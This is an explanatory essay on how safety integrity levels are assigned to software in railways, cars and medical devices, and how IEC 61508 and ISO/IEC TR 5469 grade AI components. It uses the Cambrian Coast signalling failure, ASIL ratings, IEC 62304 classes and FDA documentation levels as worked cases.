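That could work only if the screen showed what the radio block centre held, independently of the reload. If the reload failed once in 1,000 restarts and signallers overlooked a missing restriction once in 100 times, then with an independent screen, service would resume without the restrictions once in 100,000 restarts, or about once in 9,000 years. But a single thread, or strand of the program, handled both the reload and the screen. When it stopped, the radio block centre received nothing and the screen went on showing the old data. The signallers could not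 catch the error, so on the same figures service would resume without the restrictions about once in 90 years. Nothing monitored this thread, although other threads checked the data links on either side every half-second.

RAIB then looked at why the evidence for the level had not revealed this. The project's list of hazards included the right aim, that the screen must always agree with the radio block centre, but neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified a separate data path. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain developed the software, probably without knowing that the two functions had to be independent. The test that should have confirmed the aim did not cover this kind of failure, and Ansaldo could not produce a documented analysis that did.

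Ansaldo also lacked a generic product safety case for this system. EN 50129 provides for such a case, which argues that a reusable product meets its target under stated conditions. Ansaldo relied instead on work for a French high-speed line that was still in development, plus an analysis of what would be different in Wales.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an observation in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo responded with a review by the French railway, SNCF, and the assessor closed the observation. Before the French line opened, its engineers moved temporary restrictions into permanent memory for operational reasons, which incidentally removed the weakness. The Welsh system kept the older design. Network Rail, the client, had also reviewed the documents, but RAIB concluded that it probably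 lacked the experience to examine them rigorously enough.

The problem was that the assessor accepted somebody else's review of a design that was about to change, not that it lacked organisational independence. RAIB reminded assessors to find out how thorough such a review was before relying on it.

RAIB could not establish for certain why the thread stopped, but the design weakness existed whatever the cause. The probable cause was a corrupted database. Laboratory tests with a corrupted database reproduced the failure, but staff had deleted the original database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

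By the time of the incident, the system had been in full service for about 58,000 hours. At the lenient end of SIL 4, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in that time would be roughly 1 in 1,700. Such a low probability is consistent with RAIB's finding that the Cambrian system's design did not achieve the intended level. People studied this installation because it failed, so it is weak evidence about SIL 4 signalling in general.

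Network Rail at first had staff re-enter every restriction by hand after a restart and send a test train to check them. Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo, then made a lasting repair by giving the radio block centre permanent memory for temporary restrictions. The new version entered service in May 2022. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the British rail regulator, reported that tests had shown the 2017 failure could no longer happen. The case for the software's integrity rested mainly on compliance with EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, earlier editions of which had also governed the original design. The tests were not a significant part of that case, because testing cannot guarantee how software will behave.

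## Cars: levels from severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, published in 2011 and now in its second edition (2018), car engineers rate each hazard on three short scales and look up the integrity level in a table. They don't first calculate how often a function may fail. A refinery has to choose a tolerable frequency first, but the car industry's table already contains that judgement.

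### From a malfunction to a level

The analysis begins with a malfunction, such as a car accelerating when nobody has pressed the pedal. Engineers pair it with each driving situation in which it could hurt someone, and ISO 26262 calls each pair a hazardous event. They assume the car has no safety mechanism against the malfunction, much as process engineers first estimate the risk without the trip.

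Each hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity is how bad the injuries could be, exposure is how often drivers are in that situation, and controllability is how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, give the classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
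|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that adding the three class numbers gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is graded "quality management" (QM), which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Each scale also has a class 0, used for example when an event injures nobody, and a 0 on any scale means no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations in the table above, one gives ASIL D, three give C, six give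 B, eight give A and eighteen give QM.

Adding class numbers roughly multiplies probabilities, because one step on a scale is often about a tenfold change. For example, up to 1 person in 100 fails to avoid the harm at C1, and up to 1 in 10 at C2.

Suppose a team rates unintended acceleration in three situations:

| Situation | S | E | C | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a crossing while people walk in front of the car | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
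| On a motorway with the next car far ahead | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Boarding a ferry, with crew standing on the ramp | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | ASIL A |

A driver on the motorway has several seconds to brake. A driver on the ferry has no more time than one at the crossing, but most people board a ferry less than once a year. All three events lead to the same safety goal, that the car must not accelerate without a command. The goal takes the strictest of the three events' levels, ASIL D, and so do the hardware and software that must achieve it.

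Other malfunctions rated ASIL D include an airbag going off for no reason and some kinds of unwanted braking or steering, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). Failed brake lights are rated ASIL B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides is rated ASIL A.

### How the choice of situations affects the level

The exposure rating depends on how finely the engineers divide driving into situations. If the team split the crossing into ten situations by weather, daylight and type of road, each might happen only a few times a year. Each would then be rated E2, and the level would fall from D to B even though pedestrians were in the same danger. ISO 26262 forbids a list of situations so detailed that it lowers the level inappropriately, but reviewers have to judge when a list is too detailed.

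Exposure can also mean either how often a situation arises or what share of driving time it takes up (*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, 2021). Drivers reverse on almost every trip but spend very little time doing it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) suggests using frequency for a system that must respond to a brief event, such as another car cutting in, and duration for a failure that could happen at any moment while the situation lasts, such as sudden acceleration behind a truck. IEC 61508 separates on-demand from continuous functions in much the same way.

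The German Association of the Automotive Industry publishes a catalogue of situations with exposure ratings. People who use such data still disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings, and *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) treats this disagreement as a reason to rate pessimistically. But Khastgir and colleagues note that the industry always has a motive to arrive at lower levels, because higher ones cost much more.

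### What ASIL D adds to ASIL A

The level affects how engineers test the software, how reliable the hardware must be and who reviews the result. These are some of the differences:

| | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting faults when testing units of software | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Comparing the code's behaviour with the design model's | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
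| Limit on dangerous random hardware failures per hour | None | 10⁻⁷ (advisory) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Share of hardware failures that must not be dangerous on their own | None | 90% (advisory) | 97% | 99% |
| Who makes the final safety assessment | Not required | Another person (advisory) | Another team | Another department or organisation |

A tester might inject a fault by feeding the program an impossible pedal reading and checking that the car does not accelerate. At ASIL A, the developer can more easily justify leaving this test out.

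The hardware limits matter because car makers sell so many cars. A million cars that each run 300 hours a year run for 300 million hours in total. They would have about three dangerous hardware failures a year for one safety goal at the ASIL D limit, and about 30 at the ASIL C limit. As in the railway standards, these limits do not cover software mistakes. Engineers often compare ASIL D with SIL 3, but ISO 26262 contains no official conversion.

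Someone from another department or organisation must review the hazard analysis, whatever the project's level, because a mistake there could put the whole project on the wrong level. The reviewer may still work for the car maker, so this rule is less strict than the railway rule for assessors.

### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 permits decomposition. Engineers assign the same requirement to two independent elements, each able to meet it alone, and develop each to a lower level. Two elements at ASIL B can together meet ASIL D, and so can one at C and one at A. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the two elements' levels must add up to the original level. Decomposition does not relax the hardware failure limits for the combined system.

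An electric steering lock, for example, holds the wheel while the car is parked. If it engaged on the road, the driver could not steer, so the requirement to prevent this is rated ASIL D. One controller sends the locking command only when the car is stationary, and a separate circuit cuts the lock's power whenever the car is moving. Either one alone keeps the wheel free, so a manufacturer can develop both to ASIL B.

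Now suppose the controller and the circuit both read the same speed signal, and it freezes at zero on the motorway. Both treat the car as parked, so the ASIL D requirement depends on a single signal that the company has developed only to ASIL B. The Cambrian signalling system had a similar flaw. ISO 26262 requires an analysis to find such shared causes of failure. The company must then either give one element its own source of speed data or develop the shared signal to ASIL D.

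*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* lists independence, redundancy and diversity among the conditions for decomposition. It includes diversity because separately written programs can share mistakes.

Another difficulty is that a car's sensors can fail together. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect one. In their example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, the system should fail in about 1 encounter in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many. But if heavy spray defeated two sensors at once in 1 encounter in 10,000, the system would fail in about 1 in 9,000.

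Even if the sensors were independent, they could not be given a lower ASIL, because each has to meet the requirement by itself and no single sensor detects every pedestrian. Werling and colleagues therefore keep all three at the original level.

### Parts that come before the car

A chip maker may design a microcontroller years before it knows which cars will contain it, so it cannot analyse the hazards of a particular car. ISO 26262 allows it to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker assumes a use, such as electric steering, and an integrity level. It documents what the rest of the car must do, then develops the chip to the assumed level.

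The car maker has to check these assumptions against the actual design. Suppose the supplier assumed that a car could tolerate a fault for 100 milliseconds, and built a chip that takes 60 milliseconds to report an internal fault. If a fault in one car's steering system becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds, the chip is too slow for that car, even though the supplier followed the ASIL D methods correctly. The car maker then needs a different chip or a faster monitor outside it. A steering system does not necessarily meet ASIL D just because it contains a part listed as ASIL D on its data sheet.

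### Whether experts give the same ratings

Khastgir and colleagues asked 12 engineers to rate the same two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. Eight of the engineers were safety specialists who had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions. The engineers worked in three groups of four for four rounds of 25 minutes, and the researchers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds. For the last two rounds, the groups also had written rules for deriving severity and controllability from quantities such as speed and distance.

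| Round | Written rules | Pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In round 2, one group decided that ordinary quality procedures were enough for a collision that the other two placed at the second-highest level. The written rules brought no clear improvement. The groups disagreed more about controllability after they received the rules, and when all three finally chose ASIL A for the braking event, one still rated its severity higher. By then the engineers had discussed the same events three times, so practice may explain the agreement as well as the rules do. The researchers had written no rule for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the groups disagreed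 about exposure too.

The groups attributed the differences to their members' experience and training, and to different assumptions about the pod. The experiment is good evidence that experts can disagree widely, but with only 12 people, two events and little information about the vehicle, it is a weak basis for estimating how much they usually do. The pod also had no driver, which makes controllability unusually hard to rate.

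Agreement was much higher in a newer study. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all involving a car producing unrequested drive force. Two engineers reviewed each case after training on the definitions and on borderline examples, and they agreed about 90 percent of the time. But they were reviewing ratings from earlier workshops, which makes agreement easier than rating cases from scratch, and the study covered only one malfunction.

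Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to nine AI models, including GPT-5.5. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the ASIL, on a measure that counts every level equally. When instructed to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly rated 41 percent of the ASIL A to C cases as QM, compared with 15 percent without that instruction. They often described the hazards plausibly, but misjudging controllability was a major source of their errors. Stronger models than the nine tested have since appeared.

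Controllability is the one rating engineers can test directly, by putting ordinary drivers in a simulator or on a track. The industry's code of practice accepts C2 if 20 drivers all cope with the malfunction. If only 85 percent of all drivers could cope, a group of 20 would still all succeed about 4 percent of the time. The test therefore supports a figure of roughly 85 percent, but C2 requires 90. Showing 99 percent, as C1 requires, would take about 300 drivers without a failure, so claims of C1 tend to rely on expert judgement.

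In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler tested that judgement in a BMW simulator. Nineteen employees who had worked on controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance drove through eight critical scenarios and rated how serious each was. The spread of ratings differed significantly between the two groups in only one scenario, although the experts' ratings should have been closer together if expertise made them more precise. The experts tended to rate the scenarios as more serious, which errs on the side of safety if they were wrong.

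Ellims and Monkhouse (2012) argued in *Agonising Over ASILS* that the emphasis on ASILs was misplaced and could even be counterproductive for building a safe system. They drew on their work on an electric motor that fits inside a wheel.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers specified. An automatic braking system may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall even though every component is working as designed, and the engineers then have no malfunction to rate. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes, which the standard covers only if the specification already requires the car to adapt to bad roads.

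ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by systems that are working as designed. Engineers search for situations that lead to dangerous behaviour, improve the design and repeat the search, and they keep monitoring the cars after sale. Under ISO 26262, engineers normally remove a fault, but they cannot make a camera recognise every pedestrian in all conditions, so the company has to decide how often the system may make mistakes. ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, according to *Risk Management Core* (2023).

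Lane-keeping assistance shows what each standard covers. If the system turns the wheel violently, even a driver with both hands on it cannot control the turn, so preventing this is rated ASIL D. A simple limit on steering force prevents it without any camera. A gentle drift out of the lane is easy to correct and is usually rated QM. Under ISO 21448, the company could accept one such drift per 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate with about 3,000 hours of driving without a drift.

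### When nobody is driving

This division of work depends on a driver who is ready to take over. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) conclude that controllability cannot apply directly to a vehicle with no driver. Pedestrians and other motorists may still get out of the way, but if they cannot, the rating has to be C3. A hazard previously rated C1 then rises by two levels, from QM to ASIL B or from B to D.

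Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose two measures to fill the gap. One is how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. The other is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. They would also compare the backup's intended performance with what it achieves in each setting, because a truck designed to pull over cannot do so if the hard shoulder is blocked. The proposal does not yet include calibrated thresholds for its classes.

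BMW faced the problem with a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Werling and colleagues describe the company's approach using a simplified example in which the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, and the BMW will crash if it does not react. One such crash in ten is fatal. To keep deaths from this cause to one in a billion hours, the BMW may fail to react in only 1 encounter in 2 million, a stricter limit than SIL 4 sets for a function that acts on demand. Yet the ratings are S3, E2 and C3, which add up to 8 and give only ASIL B.

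The ASIL sets how rigorously BMW's engineers must develop the software, but not how often the sensors may miss the obstacle. They need the calculation to set that limit. They base an overall target on a comparison with human drivers, who in the example cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by road testing alone would take about 20 million hours without such an injury, so they measure each sensor separately and combine the results in a simulation. If a function still cannot meet its target, they may remove it, as they advise for automatic lane changes in another example.

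*The Quantitative Risk Norm*, by Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, goes further and proposes setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence when analysing the hazards of automated driving. Car makers would then start from tolerable rates, as refineries and railways do, and would need evidence that their vehicles meet them.

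## Medical software: three classes based on the worst injury

Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, a program's class depends mainly on the worst injury that could follow if it failed. A refinery estimates how often an automatic shutdown system may fail, and a car maker estimates how often people will be in the dangerous situation, but a medical software manufacturer doesn't make either estimate.

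### Assuming that the software will fail

The standard dates from 2006 and has three classes. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, a software failure cannot cause injury in class A, could cause a non-serious injury in class B, and could cause death or serious injury in class C. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

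Some infusion pumps deliver strong painkillers into a vein. If a software error could multiply the dose by ten, the patient could stop breathing, so the software starts in class C. The manufacturer cannot lower the class by arguing that such an error is very unlikely, because it must assume that the probability of a software failure is 1.

Because the probability of mistakes in software is so hard to estimate, a guide from BSI, the British standards body, advises manufacturers to judge most software risks by severity alone and to focus on finding mistakes that could lead to harm.

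The rule applies only to choosing the class. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, says manufacturers tend to overlook this. It recommends that they estimate the actual probability of software defects when assessing the risk of the device itself.

Because the classification assumes that the software will fail, a company cannot reach a lower class by claiming a failure rate that nobody can check. However, the class therefore does not indicate how reliable the software is. A pump program that gives an overdose once in a thousand infusions is in the same class as one that does so once in ten million.

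### Lowering the class from outside the software

Protection outside the software can lower the class. Since the amendment in IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the manufacturer first considers all external protections for the patient if the software fails. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is in class A, even if a failure could still contribute to harm. If the risk is unacceptable, the choice between B and C depends on the worst injury that could still occur. LDRA notes that under the original rules, only hardware could lower the class.

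Suppose the pump maker adds a mechanical valve that limits the flow to a safe rate, and the valve fails in 1 infusion in 100,000. Because the maker has to assume that the software fails, the chance of an overdose is 1 in 100,000. The standard does not let the maker lower that figure to one in a billion by claiming that the software fails only once in 10,000 infusions, so the maker has to justify the lower class with the valve alone.

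Each company's management decides what risk is acceptable, so two companies could put the same pump program in different classes. The class reflects how much the patient depends on the software, so a dangerous device can contain class A software if something else reliably prevents the harm.

External protection can also be a separate program or a procedure, such as a nurse comparing the dose with the prescription. Like the signallers' check on the Cambrian line, the nurse's check works only if the display shows the dose the pump is actually delivering, not just the programmed dose.

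Software that controls a risk takes its class from that risk, so adding a second program does not remove the need for high-class software. A monitoring program that prevents a fatal overdose, for example, belongs in class C. In cars, by contrast, decomposition can lower the level of both elements.

### What each class must document

The class determines which development steps the manufacturer has to carry out and record. These are the main ones under the 2015 rules:

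| Step | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan and software requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis of how the software could contribute to harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture (the main parts and how they connect) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separation between parts, where safety depends on it | No | No | Yes |
| Detailed design of each unit and its connections | No | No | Yes |
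| Verification of individual units | No | Yes | Yes, with extra criteria |
| Tests of the units working together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of the complete software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version control, maintenance and handling of reported problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before 2015, class A software did not have to be tested as a whole. Class B still adds more than 25 numbered requirements to those for class A, while class C adds only six more. The standard sets no target failure rate and, unlike the railway tables, does not rank techniques by class.

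A manufacturer can give parts of a program different classes. It might run them on separate processors that share no resources, to keep a fault in one part from affecting another. If it develops several parts together, it must follow the rules for the highest class among them, unless it documents a reason for using a lower one.

Older software has an easier route to compliance. If a product is already on sale without enough evidence that its developers followed the current standard, the manufacturer identifies which required records are missing, estimates how much producing them would reduce risk, and decides which to produce. At a minimum, it needs records of tests on the complete software.

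### The draft second edition

The 2015 version was still current in late 2026, although a new edition would replace the three classes with two. The Johner Institute reports that an earlier attempt at a second edition ended around the turn of 2022, and that a new committee draft in 2025 attracted almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the working group was planning a second committee draft. The institute expects the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) still described the edition as a draft that cannot replace the published standard in conformity claims.

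The draft calls the new grades software process rigor levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II combines B and C. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains the change as a simplification that also brings the standard closer to IEC 81001-5-1, which covers the security of health software. The merger loses little detail because only six requirements separate B from C, but it would put software that could cause only minor injuries at the same level as software that could cause death.

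Members of the German standards committee have discussed letting manufacturers restore much of the old distinction between Classes B and C in their own development plans. The lowest level could become stricter than Class A, which does not require architectural planning today. Slides published by Qualio, a supplier of quality-management software, list such planning for both levels.

### The FDA's two documentation levels

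American manufacturers need a second grade, which determines how much software documentation they send to the FDA when they apply to sell a device. It does not prescribe how they develop the software. The FDA's 2005 guidance had three "levels of concern": Major if a failure could lead to death or serious injury, Moderate if it could lead to minor injury, and Minor if injury was unlikely. Indirect harm also counted, for example when a wrong reading led a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

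In June 2023 the FDA replaced these with two documentation levels. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a software failure or flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. Other devices need only Basic documentation. The word "probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks, so the grade depends slightly on likelihood. A hospital ventilator needs Enhanced documentation because mistimed breaths could kill the patient, while a forehead thermometer needs only Basic.

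Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras (2023) gave the FDA's reasons in *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance*. The agency wanted to get safe and effective devices to patients sooner, give clearer guidance, and require no more paperwork than its reviewers needed. It also wanted to match a 2016 change in the law and the recognised software standards. Companies commenting on the draft had asked for more flexibility and more worked examples, and the FDA increased the number of examples from 5 to 27.

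The old scheme also had automatic triggers. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar transcript, gives the example of software for use with a drug, which was always Major. Under the new guidance, the FDA generally recommends Enhanced documentation for such products, but a manufacturer can argue for Basic. FDA staff expected Major devices to become Enhanced and many Moderate ones to become Basic. This changes what the manufacturer submits:

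| Document | Minor (2005) | Moderate (2005) | Major (2005) | Basic (2023) | Enhanced (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | Summary | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Architecture diagram | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specification | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test protocols for individual units | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| List of known faults that remain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

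The simplification therefore saves work mainly for makers of devices that used to be Moderate, who no longer have to submit a design specification but must still keep one on file. Makers of devices that used to be Minor now submit more than before.

The FDA's level also differs from the IEC class because manufacturers determine it before considering any risk controls, whereas IEC 62304 lets them count controls outside the software. The infusion pump with the mechanical valve could therefore contain class A software and still need Enhanced documentation. A manufacturer can't reduce what the FDA reviews by adding a safeguard, and the reviewers can judge for themselves whether the valve is good enough.

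### Grading software by the use of its output

A pump can harm a patient directly, but many medical programs only produce information, so the harm from a wrong result depends on what somebody does with it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, built its framework *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) on this idea. The framework covers programs that have a medical purpose of their own and are not part of a physical device.

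The framework combines two factors. One is the use of the output. It may inform a decision without prompting immediate action, drive the next step by guiding further tests or treatment, or serve directly to treat or diagnose. The other is the patient's condition. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. In a serious condition, treatment is usually less urgent, which gives the user a chance to notice a wrong result. A non-serious condition changes slowly and needs only minor treatment. Together they give a category from I to IV, with IV the highest:

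| Patient's condition | Inform | Drive | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

The time available to notice an error plays much the same role as controllability in a car. For the same reason, the framework treats a serious condition as critical if untrained people will use the software without a specialist's support.

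The category depends on the intended use, which the manufacturer states. Take a program that analyses a night's sound recording for signs of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. If the condition counts as serious, the same code can fall into any of the four categories:

| Intended use | Use of output | Condition | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise recordings for a doctor's files | Inform | Serious | I |
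| Help a clinic choose patients for a full overnight study | Drive | Serious | II |
| Diagnose patients at a specialist clinic | Diagnose | Serious | III |
| Diagnose people at home without a specialist | Diagnose | Treated as critical | IV |

The categories are not legally binding, and each country keeps its own rules for classifying devices. The framework also leaves out some factors that affect safety, such as whether users can see how the program reached its result.

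*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, January 2025) supplements the matrix. It applies to all medical device software, including programs inside physical devices, and adds no new categories. It gives manufacturers a much longer list of features to describe before anyone assigns a grade, including who will use the software, where, at what point in the patient's care, and with how much human oversight.

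This longer description separates uses that the matrix puts in the same category. Suppose doctors at one clinic review every apnoea result, while doctors at another see only the recordings that the program hasn't classified as normal and dismissed. In both clinics the program drives the choice of patients, which puts it in category II. But in the second clinic, nobody will catch a patient whom the program wrongly dismisses. Under the 2025 guidance, otherwise identical products are distinct devices if they are for different contexts of use.

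### Narrowing the intended use

The main objection to grading by intended use is that manufacturers can lower the grade by stating a more modest use. A company might describe its apnoea program as an aid for choosing patients (category II) while expecting busy clinics to treat the result as a diagnosis (category III).

Regulators look beyond the label to determine intended use. IMDRF defines it as the manufacturer's objective intent, as shown in its specifications, instructions and other information. Under the American rules that the FDA cites, evidence of intent can also come from the product's design and how it is distributed. If the apnoea program displays a diagnosis and the sales staff promise that clinics can skip the overnight study, calling it an "aid" will not help the company much. When choosing the documentation level, manufacturers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse,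 whether intentional or not. IMDRF's 2025 guidance encourages more precise descriptions, including how the output fits into a patient's care and whether it replaces an existing step.

A narrow claim can also be legitimate, because it limits what the company may advertise and the narrower use may be safer. Regulators have described starting with a narrow claim as a way to gather evidence. According to MobiHealthNews' *FDA floats new draft guidance, created by international group*, the draft allowed for a program that at first only informs decisions about a serious condition. Data from that use could later support a claim that it drives those decisions or makes the diagnosis.

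The regulators' answer is strongest when the company's own conduct shows a wider purpose, and weaker when users change their habits after the sale. Doctors who have seen the apnoea program's results match the overnight study's 200 times may stop ordering the study, although the company never suggested it. The program would then be used for a category III purpose with only the evidence for category II, and the company might not find out until a patient was harmed.

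## How these standards grade AI and autonomous software

Most methods that an integrity level requires assume that somebody specified the software's behaviour and then wrote the code line by line. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers may have no complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and a reviewer cannot tell from its millions of numerical weights what it will do in fog. The general safety standard, IEC 61508, advises against AI at most integrity levels. Newer documents grade AI by its influence on a safety function and by how well engineers can check it. An American military standard grades all software partly by how far it can act without a person.

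### The AI row in IEC 61508

Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has a table of techniques for designing the structure of a program. The table marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. As in the railway tables, a developer can justify an exception.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, connect the row to a passage in part 7 of the standard, which describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. This is an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, not a neural network. For example, if a reactor's temperature sensor failed, such a system might work out the temperature from the pressure and flow and keep the plant running. The worry is that the controller would then behave in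 ways nobody had predicted. The next row in the table, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same marks.

Braband and Schäbe conclude that the row does not fit AI that performs the control function itself, because performing that function is not a reaction to a fault. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) read the row more broadly in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, arguing that IEC 61508 in practice forbids AI in much critical infrastructure and that the standards for trains, process plants and machinery are just as strict. A companion table lists properties that AI could compromise, including correctness, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design.

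The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't help a developer much. Even where the row doesn't apply, safety software under IEC 61508 should still be predictable and testable, and neural networks are hard to predict and test.

The next edition of IEC 61508 leaves AI mostly to other documents. The voting draft of part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), only refers to outside guidance on AI. The draft of part 1, which BSI put out for comment in Britain, uses three software technology classes. IEC 61508 would apply to class I as it stands, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the part 1 draft says only that a SIL can apply to the hardware running the software, but the part 3 draft also includes class III software in its scope.

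Sovrano and Masetti expected a revised or replacement standard by 2024. According to IEC's project record, voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 and the new edition was still in development.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It offers guidance and sets no requirements. Its classification starts with six usage levels, which describe how the AI could affect a safety function. The examples here are for a factory robot that must stop if a person comes too close:

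| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | Recognises a person and stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | Looks for signs that a safety sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that decides automatically | Writes part of the program that stops the robot |
| B2 | Helps develop a function that does not | Writes part of the program that reports sensor wear |
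| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect | Plans the robot's movements, so that poor plans make emergency stops more frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | Counts finished parts on another computer |

The technology class describes how well existing safety standards cover a technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with those standards. A short decision tree that a reviewer can read in full might be class I. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that cover what the standards lack. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A large language model that has to follow any instruction in plain language would probably be in class III today.

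The usage level and the class together determine what the developer should do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Follow existing safety standards | Add requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate methods known |
| D | No special requirements for the AI | No special requirements for the AI | No special requirements for the AI |

This table does not include severity, so level A1 covers both an AI that prevents bruises and one that prevents explosions. Engineers have to capture that difference in the SIL of the safety function, which they set in the usual way.

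To find the extra requirements for class II, developers divide the work into collecting data, learning from it and producing outputs. For each stage, they choose desirable properties, then methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the result (Egawa and Mariani, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, 2022). For the robot's person detector, one desirable property might be that the data covers everyone who could enter the area. Developers could photograph workers in every type of protective clothing under every lighting condition, and require a minimum number of pictures for each combination.

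TR 5469 also suggests three ways to make a system tolerate the AI's mistakes. A simple backup can take over when a detector picks up a problem, for instance by cutting the robot's power. A supervising program can restrict the AI to safe actions, such as speeds below a fixed limit. If neither is possible, several AI components can vote. Egawa and Mariani recommend that different teams build these components with different training data and labelling rules, because components trained on the same pictures are likely to miss the same people.

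The easiest way to meet the guidance is to keep AI out of the safety function altogether. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) design a system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the size of the leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate shutdown system with a conventional controller closes the valves if hydrogen reaches about 4 percent of the air, the concentration at which it can burn. The AI and the shutdown system read the same sensors, but a wrong forecast cannot stop the valves from closing, so Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D.

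That classification depends on how the operators behave. Suppose the shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and careful operators let a leak get bad enough to need it only once in ten years. Both protections would then fail about once in 10,000 years. If operators came to trust the AI's reassuring forecasts and the shutdown system was needed once a year, both would fail about once in 1,000 years. The AI would have made an accident ten times as likely without changing the shutdown system, and an indirect effect of this kind belongs at level C.

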